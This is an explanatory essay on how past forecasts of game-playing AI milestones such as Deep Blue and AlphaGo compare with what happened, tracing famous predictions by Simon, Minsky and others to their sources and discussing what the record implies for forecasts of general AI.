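# What errors in forecasting game-playing AI imply for forecasts of general AI

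## The games, the forecasts and the question about general AI

Since the 1950s, researchers have forecast when computers would beat the best human players at chess, Go, poker and other games. The dates in most of the well-known forecasts have passed, so the forecasts can be checked against what happened. Nobody has yet built general AI, meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do, so forecasts of it can't be compared with an actual arrival date. People who argue about when it will arrive often use the record from games instead, and they draw opposite lessons from it.

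### Game milestones

A game milestone is a stated level of play whose date someone can forecast in advance and check afterwards. Usually the level is beating the best humans at a named game. The main ones are these:

| Game | Program | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Chinook | August 1994 | Took the man-machine world title when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew through illness after six draws |
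| Chess | Deep Blue | May 1997 | Beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match |
| Go | AlphaGo | March 2016 | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, 4–1 |
| Poker, two players (no-limit hold'em) | Libratus | January 2017 | Beat four specialist professionals over 120,000 hands |
| Poker, six players (no-limit hold'em) | Pluribus | Reported July 2019 | Beat professionals over 10,000 hands |
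| StarCraft II | AlphaStar | Reported October 2019 | Ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official ladder |
| Diplomacy | Cicero | Reported November 2022 | Finished in the top 10% of players who entered more than one game of an online league |
| Stratego | Ataraxos | Reported October 2026 | Beat a four-time world champion |

StarCraft II is a video game in which players command armies in real time. Diplomacy players negotiate alliances in ordinary language before they move, and Stratego players hide the ranks of their pieces from each other.

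These achievements differ. Chinook never won a game in the match that gave it the title, though its developers solved checkers in 2007, proving that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. AlphaStar and Cicero played far better than most people but did not beat the very best. Small changes in how a milestone is worded can also move its date by years. In two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet, the program Polaris beat a team of professionals in 2008. Programs did not beat professionals at the no-limit version until 2017. Someone who predicted in 2000 that computers would beat professionals "at poker" within ten years was right or badly wrong, depending on which game they meant.

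The methods changed between Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which matters for the forecasts. Plaat's textbook on game-playing AI, *Learning to Play* (2026), explains that Deep Blue combined a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies, with an evaluation function, which gives each resulting position a numeric score. For Go, researchers turned in 2006 to Monte Carlo tree search, which samples lines of play at random and deliberately skips some moves. Go programs became much stronger, but then stayed for years at about the level of a strong amateur. AlphaGo added deep neural networks that improved by playing, and it surpassed professional players. Plaat writes that experts in computer games had thought grandmaster-level Go was at least ten years away, and had not expected a program to beat the strongest players even then.

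Forecasters are usually said to have predicted success too early for chess and too late for Go and poker. The usual examples are Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, and experts' surprise at AlphaGo. This view relies heavily on a few often-repeated cases, and later sections test whether it holds.

### Measuring the error

"Too early" and "too late" need a measure. The lead time of a forecast is the number of years between the day someone makes it and the date it names. The actual lead time runs from the same day to the event itself. Dividing the actual lead time by the forecast lead time gives the error ratio:

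error ratio = actual lead time ÷ forecast lead time

A ratio above 1 means the event came later than forecast, and a ratio below 1 means it came earlier. Simon allowed ten years in the 1957 talk, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in a study of past AI predictions. Deep Blue won forty years after the talk, so the error ratio is 40 ÷ 10 = 4.

AI researchers have more recently erred in the other direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them. The median respondent expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven with a million-dollar prize) in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. It came less than two years after the survey, compared with a forecast of nearly thirty, which is an error ratio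 of about 0.06.

Unlike a plain count of years, the ratio puts short and long forecasts on one scale. A thirty-year miss is a serious error in a ten-year forecast but a fair result for a hundred-year one. The ordinary average of several ratios can mislead, however. A forecaster with one ratio of 4 and another of 0.25 has erred by the same factor in each direction, yet the average is about 2.1, which wrongly suggests a tendency to be early. The geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1, which correctly shows no tendency either way.

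A worse problem with forecasts of general AI is that, until it exists, the only ones we can see have failed are those that predicted it too early. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machine intelligence would set off an explosive development in science by 1978, sixteen years ahead. Sixty-four years have now passed, so if the event is still in the future, Good's error ratio is at least 4 and rising. There may also be many forecasts that are too late, but we can't identify them until the event happens. Game forecasts don't have this problem for milestones that programs have already reached, which is one good reason to study them.

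### Three inferences

While investigating AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser encountered the argument that AI has been repeatedly over-hyped, so general AI will probably come later than today's forecasters expect. Some early forecasts were certainly too optimistic. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. But the argument also has to show that today's forecasters are making the same mistake. Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and found that few experts after that discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, in part because they had learned from the earlier failure. If forecasters have already adjusted for the mistakes of the 1960s, adjusting their forecasts again for the same reason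 would count those mistakes twice.

AlphaGo suggests the reverse, because the people who knew computer Go best thought the milestone was a decade away shortly before it was reached. Perhaps experts underrate machines, and general AI will come sooner than they say. Todd makes the same case from recent forecasts of AI progress outside games. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most other forecasters on the same panel expected less. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The main group Todd found too optimistic was the heads of AI companies,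 and they were only slightly so.

This is strong evidence about the past eighteen months but weaker evidence about experts in general, because nearly all of these forecasts depended on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. It did, so many of them were wrong together. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a group who mostly expected human-level AI within fifteen years, and their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were largely accurate. Todd and most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

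A more cautious reader concludes from chess and Go only that such forecasts are unreliable in both directions, and so would keep the central date but widen the range around it. Disagreement among experts also supports a wider range. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. But there is no clear point at which to stop widening. A range of 2028 to 2120 would probably contain the right date, but it would give little help to anyone who has to make a plan.

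### What the forecasts of general AI are about

Forecasters mean different things by general AI, and their dates depend on the definition. Expert surveys mostly ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the combined forecast of 2,778 AI researchers, surveyed in October 2023, gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The survey also asked when machines would be able to take over every human occupation entirely, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, though they ought to be close together, since machines that do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job.

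HLMI covers both physical and intellectual work. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by non-physical work only. Its definition requires a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

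AI in December 2026 falls short of these definitions, but by less than most people expected two years ago. Besides the Millennium Prize result, it has solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. By May, Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. AI also forecasts almost as well as the best people. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best AI systems, a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

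Among prominent forecasts, the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones. The first, a "superhuman AI researcher", is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second, "top-expert-dominating AI", is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Without a substantial deliberate slowdown, all of them think the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

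These forecasts change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the expected date for a lesser milestone, the full automation of coding, had already moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 within three months. The main cause of the November change was an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself contributed a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4% under even their most aggressive model.

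LEAP's panel expects a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's April and May survey. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert's central date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047. Readers often quote the 2050 figure without its condition. Multiplying the 80% chance of AGI this century by the 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, though medians across many people do not multiply exactly. The panel's June and July survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered the effects of slow and rapid progress and produced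 no new date.

Definitions explain only a little of the gap between 2027 and 2050. Top-expert-dominating AI is, if anything, a harder target than LEAP's AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues give it about even odds before 2028, while the LEAP experts put the chance of AGI by 2039 at around 20%. Timing may explain part of the difference, since the panel answered half a year before METR's estimate. The rest is disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The old game forecasts are evidence on that question, but what they imply depends heavily on which of them a reader picks. The panel's central date of 2050 is a lead time of 24 years. Multiplying that by Simon's error ratio of 4 gives 96 years and puts AGI in 2122, while multiplying it by the ratio of 0.06 from the mathematicians' problem gives less than a year and a half and puts AGI in 2027.

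## Tracing a famous prediction to its source

Multiplying a forecast by Simon's error ratio of 4 makes sense only if Simon made the prediction attributed to him. He did, but the original sources of some other famous AI predictions give much weaker support for the claims attributed to them.

The first step in checking a quotation is to find its earliest printing, because later copies tend to drop the conditions and the surrounding text. The original should then answer these questions:

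1. Who made the forecast, and did they write the words themselves or did a journalist report them?
2. What was their field? People who build Go programs know things about computer Go that a keen player doesn't.
3. When did they make it? The forecast may be years older than the book people cite.
4. Exactly what event did they forecast?
5. What conditions or hedges did they attach?

It also helps to know whether the forecaster later disowned the words, which usually takes other sources.

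The date of a prediction matters partly because forecasters change their minds. Muehlhauser, who tracked down the originals of many early predictions, found three by I. J. Good besides his 1962 guess of 1978. In 1959 Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or from about 1972 to 1989. In 1965 he thought an "ultraintelligent machine" was more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century, and by 1970 he expected one around 1994, give or take ten years. The predicted events aren't quite the same, but a writer who cites Good's 1970 prediction instead of his 1962 one gives a date 16 years later.

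### Simon and Newell's four predictions

Simon made the chess prediction on 14 November 1957, in a banquet address at an operations research conference in Pittsburgh. It appeared in print in Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The content was joint work with Allen Newell, a computer scientist and Simon's long-time collaborator, so the usual attribution to Simon alone is slightly wrong. Few people were better qualified to make the prediction, since the two had already written a program that proved theorems in logic, and in the same decade they wrote one of the first chess programs. The chess program played badly, and Simon conceded in Stewart's *OMNI INTERVIEW* (1994) that a ten-year-old had beaten it.

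The chess prediction was one of four, all for the next ten years. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, posted the full wording to an internet mailing list five months after Deep Blue's victory. It differs from the way Simon recalled the predictions in the 1994 interview:

| Wording in 1958 | Simon's version in 1994 |
|---|---|
| A computer will be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition" | A computer will be world chess champion |
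| A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | A computer will prove a significant theorem |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value" | A computer will compose music of aesthetic interest |
| Most psychological theories will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs | Most psychological theories will be computer programs |

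Most retellings leave out the proviso about the rules. It matters because no computer has ever literally been the world's chess champion. Sullivan pointed out that Deep Blue's match against Kasparov was not for a title that any major chess organisation recognised. Nearly everyone treats the prediction as being about beating the best human player, which is probably close to what Simon and Newell meant. On that reading, the proviso doesn't excuse the failed prediction, because the best programs of the late 1960s could beat amateurs but were far too weak to win the title even if the rules had allowed them to compete.

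Other sources have changed the predicted event. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, an encyclopaedia entry, replaces beating the champion with beating "a grand master". Programs did that several years before they beat the champion, so anyone who scores this version will find a smaller error.

Simon told Stewart that everything except the chess prediction had come true within ten years, with a possible quibble over the word "most". But he was judging easier versions of two of the predictions. His evidence for the music prediction was that he had played recordings of computer compositions to several professional musicians, who found them aesthetically interesting. In the 1957 talk, however, he had told the audience that a computer in Illinois was composing music and that a competent judge found it aesthetically interesting. By the 1994 standard, the prediction had come true before he made it.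 For the theorem prediction, the closest match Sullivan could think of was the Robbins problem, which had puzzled mathematicians for more than 60 years until a program solved it in 1996. Even then, the program proved the theorem but did not discover it.

On chess, Simon said in the same interview that he was "off by a factor of four", because it would take 40 years and not 10. The interview dates from June 1994, almost three years before Deep Blue won, so this was a new forecast, although people tend to repeat it as an admission after the event. It was a very good forecast, since forty years from the talk is November 1997 and Deep Blue won that May. Gobet's obituary, *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, reports Simon's comparison as 10 years against 30, so it is safer to calculate the ratio from the dates than to rely on anyone's memory of it.

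Simon never disowned the predictions. In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport, who was writing a paper about the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation, emailed Simon for a source for the chess prediction. Their emails survive as *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998). Simon replied that the reasons for the predictions had nothing to do with the Turing test, and advised Rapaport to read the whole article to understand them. The article based the predictions on the programs that already existed and the speed of research. Simon also called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He excused the chess error to Stewart by saying he had expected a huge increase in effort on computer chess that never came.

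The mathematician Richard Bellman objected to Simon and Newell's predictions within months. In his *Letter to the Editor* (1958), he ironically offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. In their own *Letter to the Editor* (1958), Simon and Newell summarized his complaint as a charge that their predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". The forecast is good evidence of what two leading researchers believed, but it doesn't show what scientists in general expected.

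### Simon on "any work that a man can do"

Simon's other famous forecast was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". It looks like a forecast of general AI, and a badly wrong one. Muehlhauser traced the words to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in an online list of AI predictions, takes its date from a 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, and so puts the deadline at 1985.

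The missing context matters more than the missing five years. Simon was discussing how people and machines would divide work, and he expected this to depend on comparative advantage, the economic principle that work should go to whoever gives up least by doing it. Suppose machines are better than people at every job, but much better at bookkeeping and only slightly better at driving a bulldozer. As long as machines are scarce, more gets done if they do the bookkeeping and people drive the bulldozers. Simon expected that in 1980 people would still do jobs in rough and irregular surroundings, including operating earth-moving equipment, as well as some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. He described the work behind this forecast as "armchair analysis".

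Muehlhauser concluded that it isn't clear Simon was talking about anything like HLMI. That seems right, since HLMI must do the work better and more cheaply than human workers, and Simon claimed only that machines would be able to do it. He did not predict that human workers would be redundant by 1980, and he listed jobs that would survive. But that list doesn't weaken his technical claim, because comparative advantage can leave people with jobs even when machines can do everything. The technical claim was far too optimistic, since in 1980 machines could not do most human work at any price.

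### Minsky's "three to eight years"

The most extreme of the well-known early forecasts may not be genuine. The journalist Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, then teach itself until it reached genius level a few months later. The quotation appeared in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, in Life magazine's issue of 20 November 1970. Minsky denied the quotation, but AGIRecord's list entry *Marvin Minsky* includes it, with a predicted arrival of 1978, and omits his denial.

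According to two histories of AI that Muehlhauser consulted, by Daniel Crevier and Pamela McCorduck, Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he said Darrach had made it up. People sometimes deny things they have said, but there are other reasons to distrust the article. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot and spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach described the robot hurrying from office to office, but Raphael said the team was changing computer systems during the visit and never demonstrated anything. Darrach also wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to Crevier it could barely cope with a straight corridor. The article misspelled the robot's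 name, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

Minsky's actual view in 1970 is harder to establish. In the 1997 interview he recalled agreeing with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser looked for evidence of this from the time and found none. The earliest source in which Minsky endorses the remark is from 1981, and the earliest in which McCarthy says anything like it is from 1977. By then the field had suffered disappointments, and Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was. The 1970 rebuttal might settle the matter, but nobody seems to have produced a copy.

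Two statements Minsky made before the article are undisputed. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he predicted that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. The 1967 forecast, which he wrote himself, is the one to cite as an example of his optimism.

### How far the early hype went

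Muehlhauser concluded from cases like these that people commonly exaggerate the hype implied by some of the best-known early predictions, though he did not conclude that there was none. Checking the sources confirms that Good, Simon and Minsky all made very optimistic forecasts. The roboticist Hans Moravec also later wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

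But more cautious statements from the same years get quoted much less. In a widely read 1960 paper, the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider expected people and computers to work in partnership first, for a period that might last "10 or 500" years. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's picture of computing was "almost completely false". Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually be able to read, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

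The first expert survey Muehlhauser knew of dates from 1972 and covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Only 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. Two years earlier, Darrach had described a field in which everyone agreed that such a machine would come and 15 years was a common estimate. If that description had been accurate, the 27% should have been much higher. The survey is an imperfect test, because it came near the end of the optimistic period and the same people might have given shorter answers in 1960.

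### A hundred years for Go

The best-known forecasts about Go are supposed to have erred in the other direction. In July 1997, less than three months after Deep Blue's victory, *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* in The New York Times quoted someone as saying "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", then adding "maybe even longer".

The hundred-year prediction came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a fan of the game. Hut was a distinguished scientist but not an AI researcher, and he hedged both halves of the remark. The article began circulating online again in March 2016, within days of AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, and a reader could easily take the hundred years for the verdict of AI experts. The reporter also spoke to several people who worked on computer Go, including David Fotland, an engineer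 who had written one of the strongest programs, and Chen Zhixing, a retired chemistry professor whose program had won recent international competitions. Fotland said that brute-force search was worthless for Go and that a program would have to play "smart like a person". Neither man gives a date in the article.

A Taiwanese foundation had offered $1.4 million for a program that could beat a human champion, and the offer was due to expire in 2000. The reporter ended by joking that Go programmers hoped for an extension of "another century or two". This is the nearest thing to a date from the programmers, but it would be a mistake to score the reporter's joke as a forecast.

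According to the blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, Darren Cook asked computer-Go enthusiasts in 1997 when programs would reach a strong amateur level and when they would beat the world's best. His poll is much better evidence about informed opinion than one quotation from an astrophysicist, because the people he asked followed the subject.

### "A decade early"

People often say that AlphaGo arrived ten years before experts expected. On the tenth anniversary of its victory over a world champion, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo, wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the win came "a decade before many experts thought possible". The usual source for this claim is the paper that introduced AlphaGo, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). It described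 the program's October 2015 victory over the European champion, Fan Hui, as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". The original claim was therefore about beating a professional on the full-sized board without a handicap, which is easier than beating a world champion.

Silver and colleagues cited three publications for the ten-year figure. Two are surveys of game-playing programs, by Jonathan Schaeffer in 2000 and Martin Müller in 2002. These are too old to show that AlphaGo was early, because anyone who said then that the milestone was at least a decade away turned out to be right. In *Go-bot, go* (2014), Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto gave no date, but wrote that programs would eventually play as well as human grandmasters, even though progress had slowed over the past few years.

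That leaves the third publication, Alan Levinovitz's 2014 article in *Wired*, which includes an interview with Rémi Coulom. Coulom wrote Crazy Stone, one of the best Go programs of the time, and had helped invent Monte Carlo tree search, so he was as well placed as anyone to judge. Levinovitz asked him when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom replied, adding that he did not like to make predictions. Levinovitz, not Coulom, suggested that even ten years might be too optimistic.

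Ten years from 2014 is 2024, so by Coulom's estimate AlphaGo was about eight years early. That is still a large error for a ten-year forecast. But the same article mentions that Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had made much the same forecast in 2007, which pointed to 2017, one year after AlphaGo beat Lee. Michael Bowling, who developed a program that essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, was more optimistic than Coulom. When a colleague asked him in early 2015 how long superhuman Go would take, he said five years at most.

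The strongest support for the usual story comes from David Levy, whom the AlphaGo paper does not cite. In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, published a month before the match with Lee, Levy admitted that he had been telling people Go would take until about 2035. He was a former Scottish chess champion who had spent his career on game-playing programs, and he had correctly named 1997 as the year a program would beat the world chess champion. He reasoned that strong Go players can't explain why one position is better than another, so programmers had no way to extract their knowledge. AlphaGo avoided this problem by learning from records of games. Levy's forecast was about nineteen years too late, though the 2035 date comes from his own later account.

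People exaggerated Coulom's remark as they repeated it. Big Think summarised the *Wired* article by writing that "experts" expected computer dominance to remain at least ten years away, which turned one person into several and "maybe" into "at least". After AlphaGo's victory, Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* repeated the "at least a decade" without naming anyone who had predicted it, and The Escapist's *Google's AI Masters Go Board Game A Decade Early* attributed the prediction to "science". CNA, an American research organisation, later wrote that "most AI experts" had thought the victory was another 15 to 20 years away. Levy's estimate would fit that figure, but Coulom, Hsu and Bowling all gave shorter estimates.

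### How the corrections change the arguments

People who think that AI researchers always promise too much usually cite Simon and Minsky. The 1957 chess prediction still supports them, since Simon and Newell knew the subject well, named a checkable event and a date, and were wrong by a wide margin. The 1960 forecast supports them only as an example of misplaced confidence about technology. It gives no date for HLMI, so it shouldn't be used to correct forecasts that do. Replacing the *Life* quotation with Minsky's 1967 forecast would reduce the error ratio from at least 7 to about 2, if general AI arrived today and a generation is 30 years. The evidence still supports the argument that early researchers were too optimistic, but their typical error was smaller than its supporters often suggest.

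The opposite argument, that experts underrate machines, loses more support. Hut's hundred years should not count as evidence for it, because it is not an expert forecast. The remaining evidence comes from a few named people. Levy and Coulom expected a much longer wait than there was, while Hsu was about right. AlphaGo did surprise some of the people who knew computer Go best, but there is little basis for saying that the field expected another decade, because nobody seems to have surveyed it in the years just before the match. Anyone who shortens a forecast of general AI because "the experts were wrong about Go" is relying mainly on Levy's recollection and one reluctant guess by Coulom.

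## Which forecasts are cited and which are left out

By choosing which forecasts to quote, a writer can make experts look either far too optimistic or excellent at forecasting, even if every quotation is accurate. Simon and Newell's 1957 chess forecast was far too optimistic, with an error ratio of 4. But David Levy named the right year for chess, and Simon's second forecast, in 1994, was right to within about six months. A writer has a similar choice with Go. Rémi Coulom guessed ten years in 2014 and the wait was two, a ratio of 0.2. Hiroshi Yamashita, another Go programmer, extended the trend in playing strength in 2011 and expected superhuman programs in four years. They took five, a ratio of 1.25.

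### An argument for later and an argument for sooner

The usual argument for later dates, which Muehlhauser had encountered but does not endorse, starts with Simon and Minsky, early optimists who led the field. The dates they gave for a chess champion and for general AI passed with neither close to being achieved. Their failed forecasts support a later date for general AI only if the two men represented informed opinion at the time and today's forecasters share their bias.

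The first of those premises looks plausible only if some views are left out. Claude Shannon thought in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, and nearly three-quarters of the computer scientists in the 1972 survey expected to wait more than 20 years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI methods of the day in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Some histories of AI treat Dreyfus as an ill-informed crank. Muehlhauser expected to agree with them, but after reading the report he judged its criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

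If these people are included and informed opinion in the 1960s ranged from Simon's views to Shannon's, then some experts were badly wrong and others about right, which doesn't support adding years to every expert forecast. An observer at the time would have had to work out which experts to believe. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have shared Simon's optimism after fewer than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon after more than 40.

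On 27 January 2016, just after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the time left before general AI might be short. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and writes about the dangers of AI. His first premise was that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. His second was that Go masters rely on intuition, which they learn from experience and which chess-style search can't imitate. He inferred that a neural network that learns to play as they do has probably captured something basic about human intelligence. He added that Deep Blue's victory had not been a sign that general AI might be near.

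The estimate of a decade comes from the AlphaGo paper and rests mostly on Coulom's guess. Yudkowsky did not mention the forecasts by Feng-hsiung Hsu, Michael Bowling and Yamashita, which all gave earlier dates than Coulom's. By those forecasts, AlphaGo arrived a few years early or roughly on time. The premise about intuition doesn't depend on anyone's forecast, so the omission doesn't affect it, but an argument based on that premise alone is about how AlphaGo worked rather than whether experts were wrong.

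People can select events as well as forecasts. The essay *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) reached the opposite conclusion from the same game. It argued that ground-breaking results should appear all the time if general AI were close, yet nothing comparable to the match with Lee Sedol had happened in the more than two years since. It concluded that progress was too slow to produce general AI within ten years. But a two-year period that starts just after a breakthrough will usually look quiet.

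### Why some forecasts are easier to find

Nobody has to cherry-pick for the sample to end up skewed, because several filters act before a writer starts looking.

Large forecasting errors make better stories than small ones, so people cite them more often. Piet Hut's forecast that Go would take computers a hundred years circulated again when AlphaGo won. Few people quote Hsu, who knew far more about game-playing programs and whose forecast was off by one year.

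Optimists are also more likely to publish a date. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons, including that people mostly state beliefs they think others don't hold. A researcher in 1965 who expected nothing remarkable for a century had little reason to write an article about it. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications give no view on how fast the field would approach human-level AI, and thinks the researchers who gave none may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky. Even fewer published views remain from the years after the early hype. One search of the literature found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computer power. The collected forecasts therefore include the optimism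 of the 1960s but almost none of the caution that followed.

Selection also affects who becomes an expert. People are more likely to enter AI if they expect it to succeed, and more likely to work on general AI if they expect it soon (AI Impacts, *Selection bias from optimistic experts*). AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) roughly estimates, from thin data, that drawing forecasts from such optimistic groups shifts the median date by around two decades, and that relying on voluntary statements shifts it by less than one. AI Impacts expects most of these biases to be much weaker in surveys, so it estimates their size by comparing surveys with voluntary statements.

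The two effects call for different corrections. If sceptics held their views but didn't publish them, experts as a group were less wrong than the record suggests, so the correction should be smaller. If sceptics never joined the field, the experts really were too optimistic, and today's experts probably are too. Sceptics can't all have stayed out of the field, though, because Coulom and Levy both spent years on game-playing programs and expected Go to take much longer than it did.

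Finally, a forecast of "never" has no date to score. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that a theorem of mathematical logic rules out machine intelligence. His argument was poor, but it was still a forecast. An average of dates can't include it, but a median can, by ranking "never" after every date. Suppose four people say 10, 20, 30 and 60 years and three say never. The median of the dated forecasts is 25 years, while the median of all seven is 60.

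### The database of 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to replace anecdotes with a proper collection of predictions. It used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had collected from the literature. Only 95 of them included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year with a 50% chance if the forecaster gave that. A few people had predicted only something weaker than human-level AI, or something far beyond it, and Armstrong used their dates unchanged.

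The dates varied widely. Experts' forecasts were often fifty years apart, which means at least one forecast in each such pair must be wrong by 25 years or more. Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular theories about how people pick their dates. One is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. The data did not support this, since only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The other theory is that forecasters always place AI about twenty years away. About a third of the predictions (34 of 95) fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, which gives this theory some support.

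The most quoted finding in Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts and non-experts gave almost identical answers, came from a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the published data had no column for expertise. It had a column for how each person had arrived at the prediction, and 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority" there, the same as the number of supposed experts. The label seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts told them. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, was counted as an expert.

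Armstrong then divided the forecasters by what they actually did:

| Group | Forecast 10–25 years ahead | Forecast more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Each group is small, and Armstrong described the data as "incredibly sparse", but the groups look different. People working on general AI gave dates much like those of the futurists, while other AI researchers expected a longer wait. The typical date in such a collection therefore depends heavily on how many people from each group the collectors happened to include. The data don't show which group is more accurate.

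Sotala accepted the correction but argued in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that other evidence still supports the broader conclusion that AI experts are poor at predicting timelines. He cited wide disagreement among experts, many failed predictions, and psychologists' findings that people develop good judgment mainly where they get quick feedback, which nobody forecasting general AI receives. The point about feedback is sound. The disagreement shows that many individual experts must be wrong, but as AI Impacts notes, their combined forecast could still be informative.

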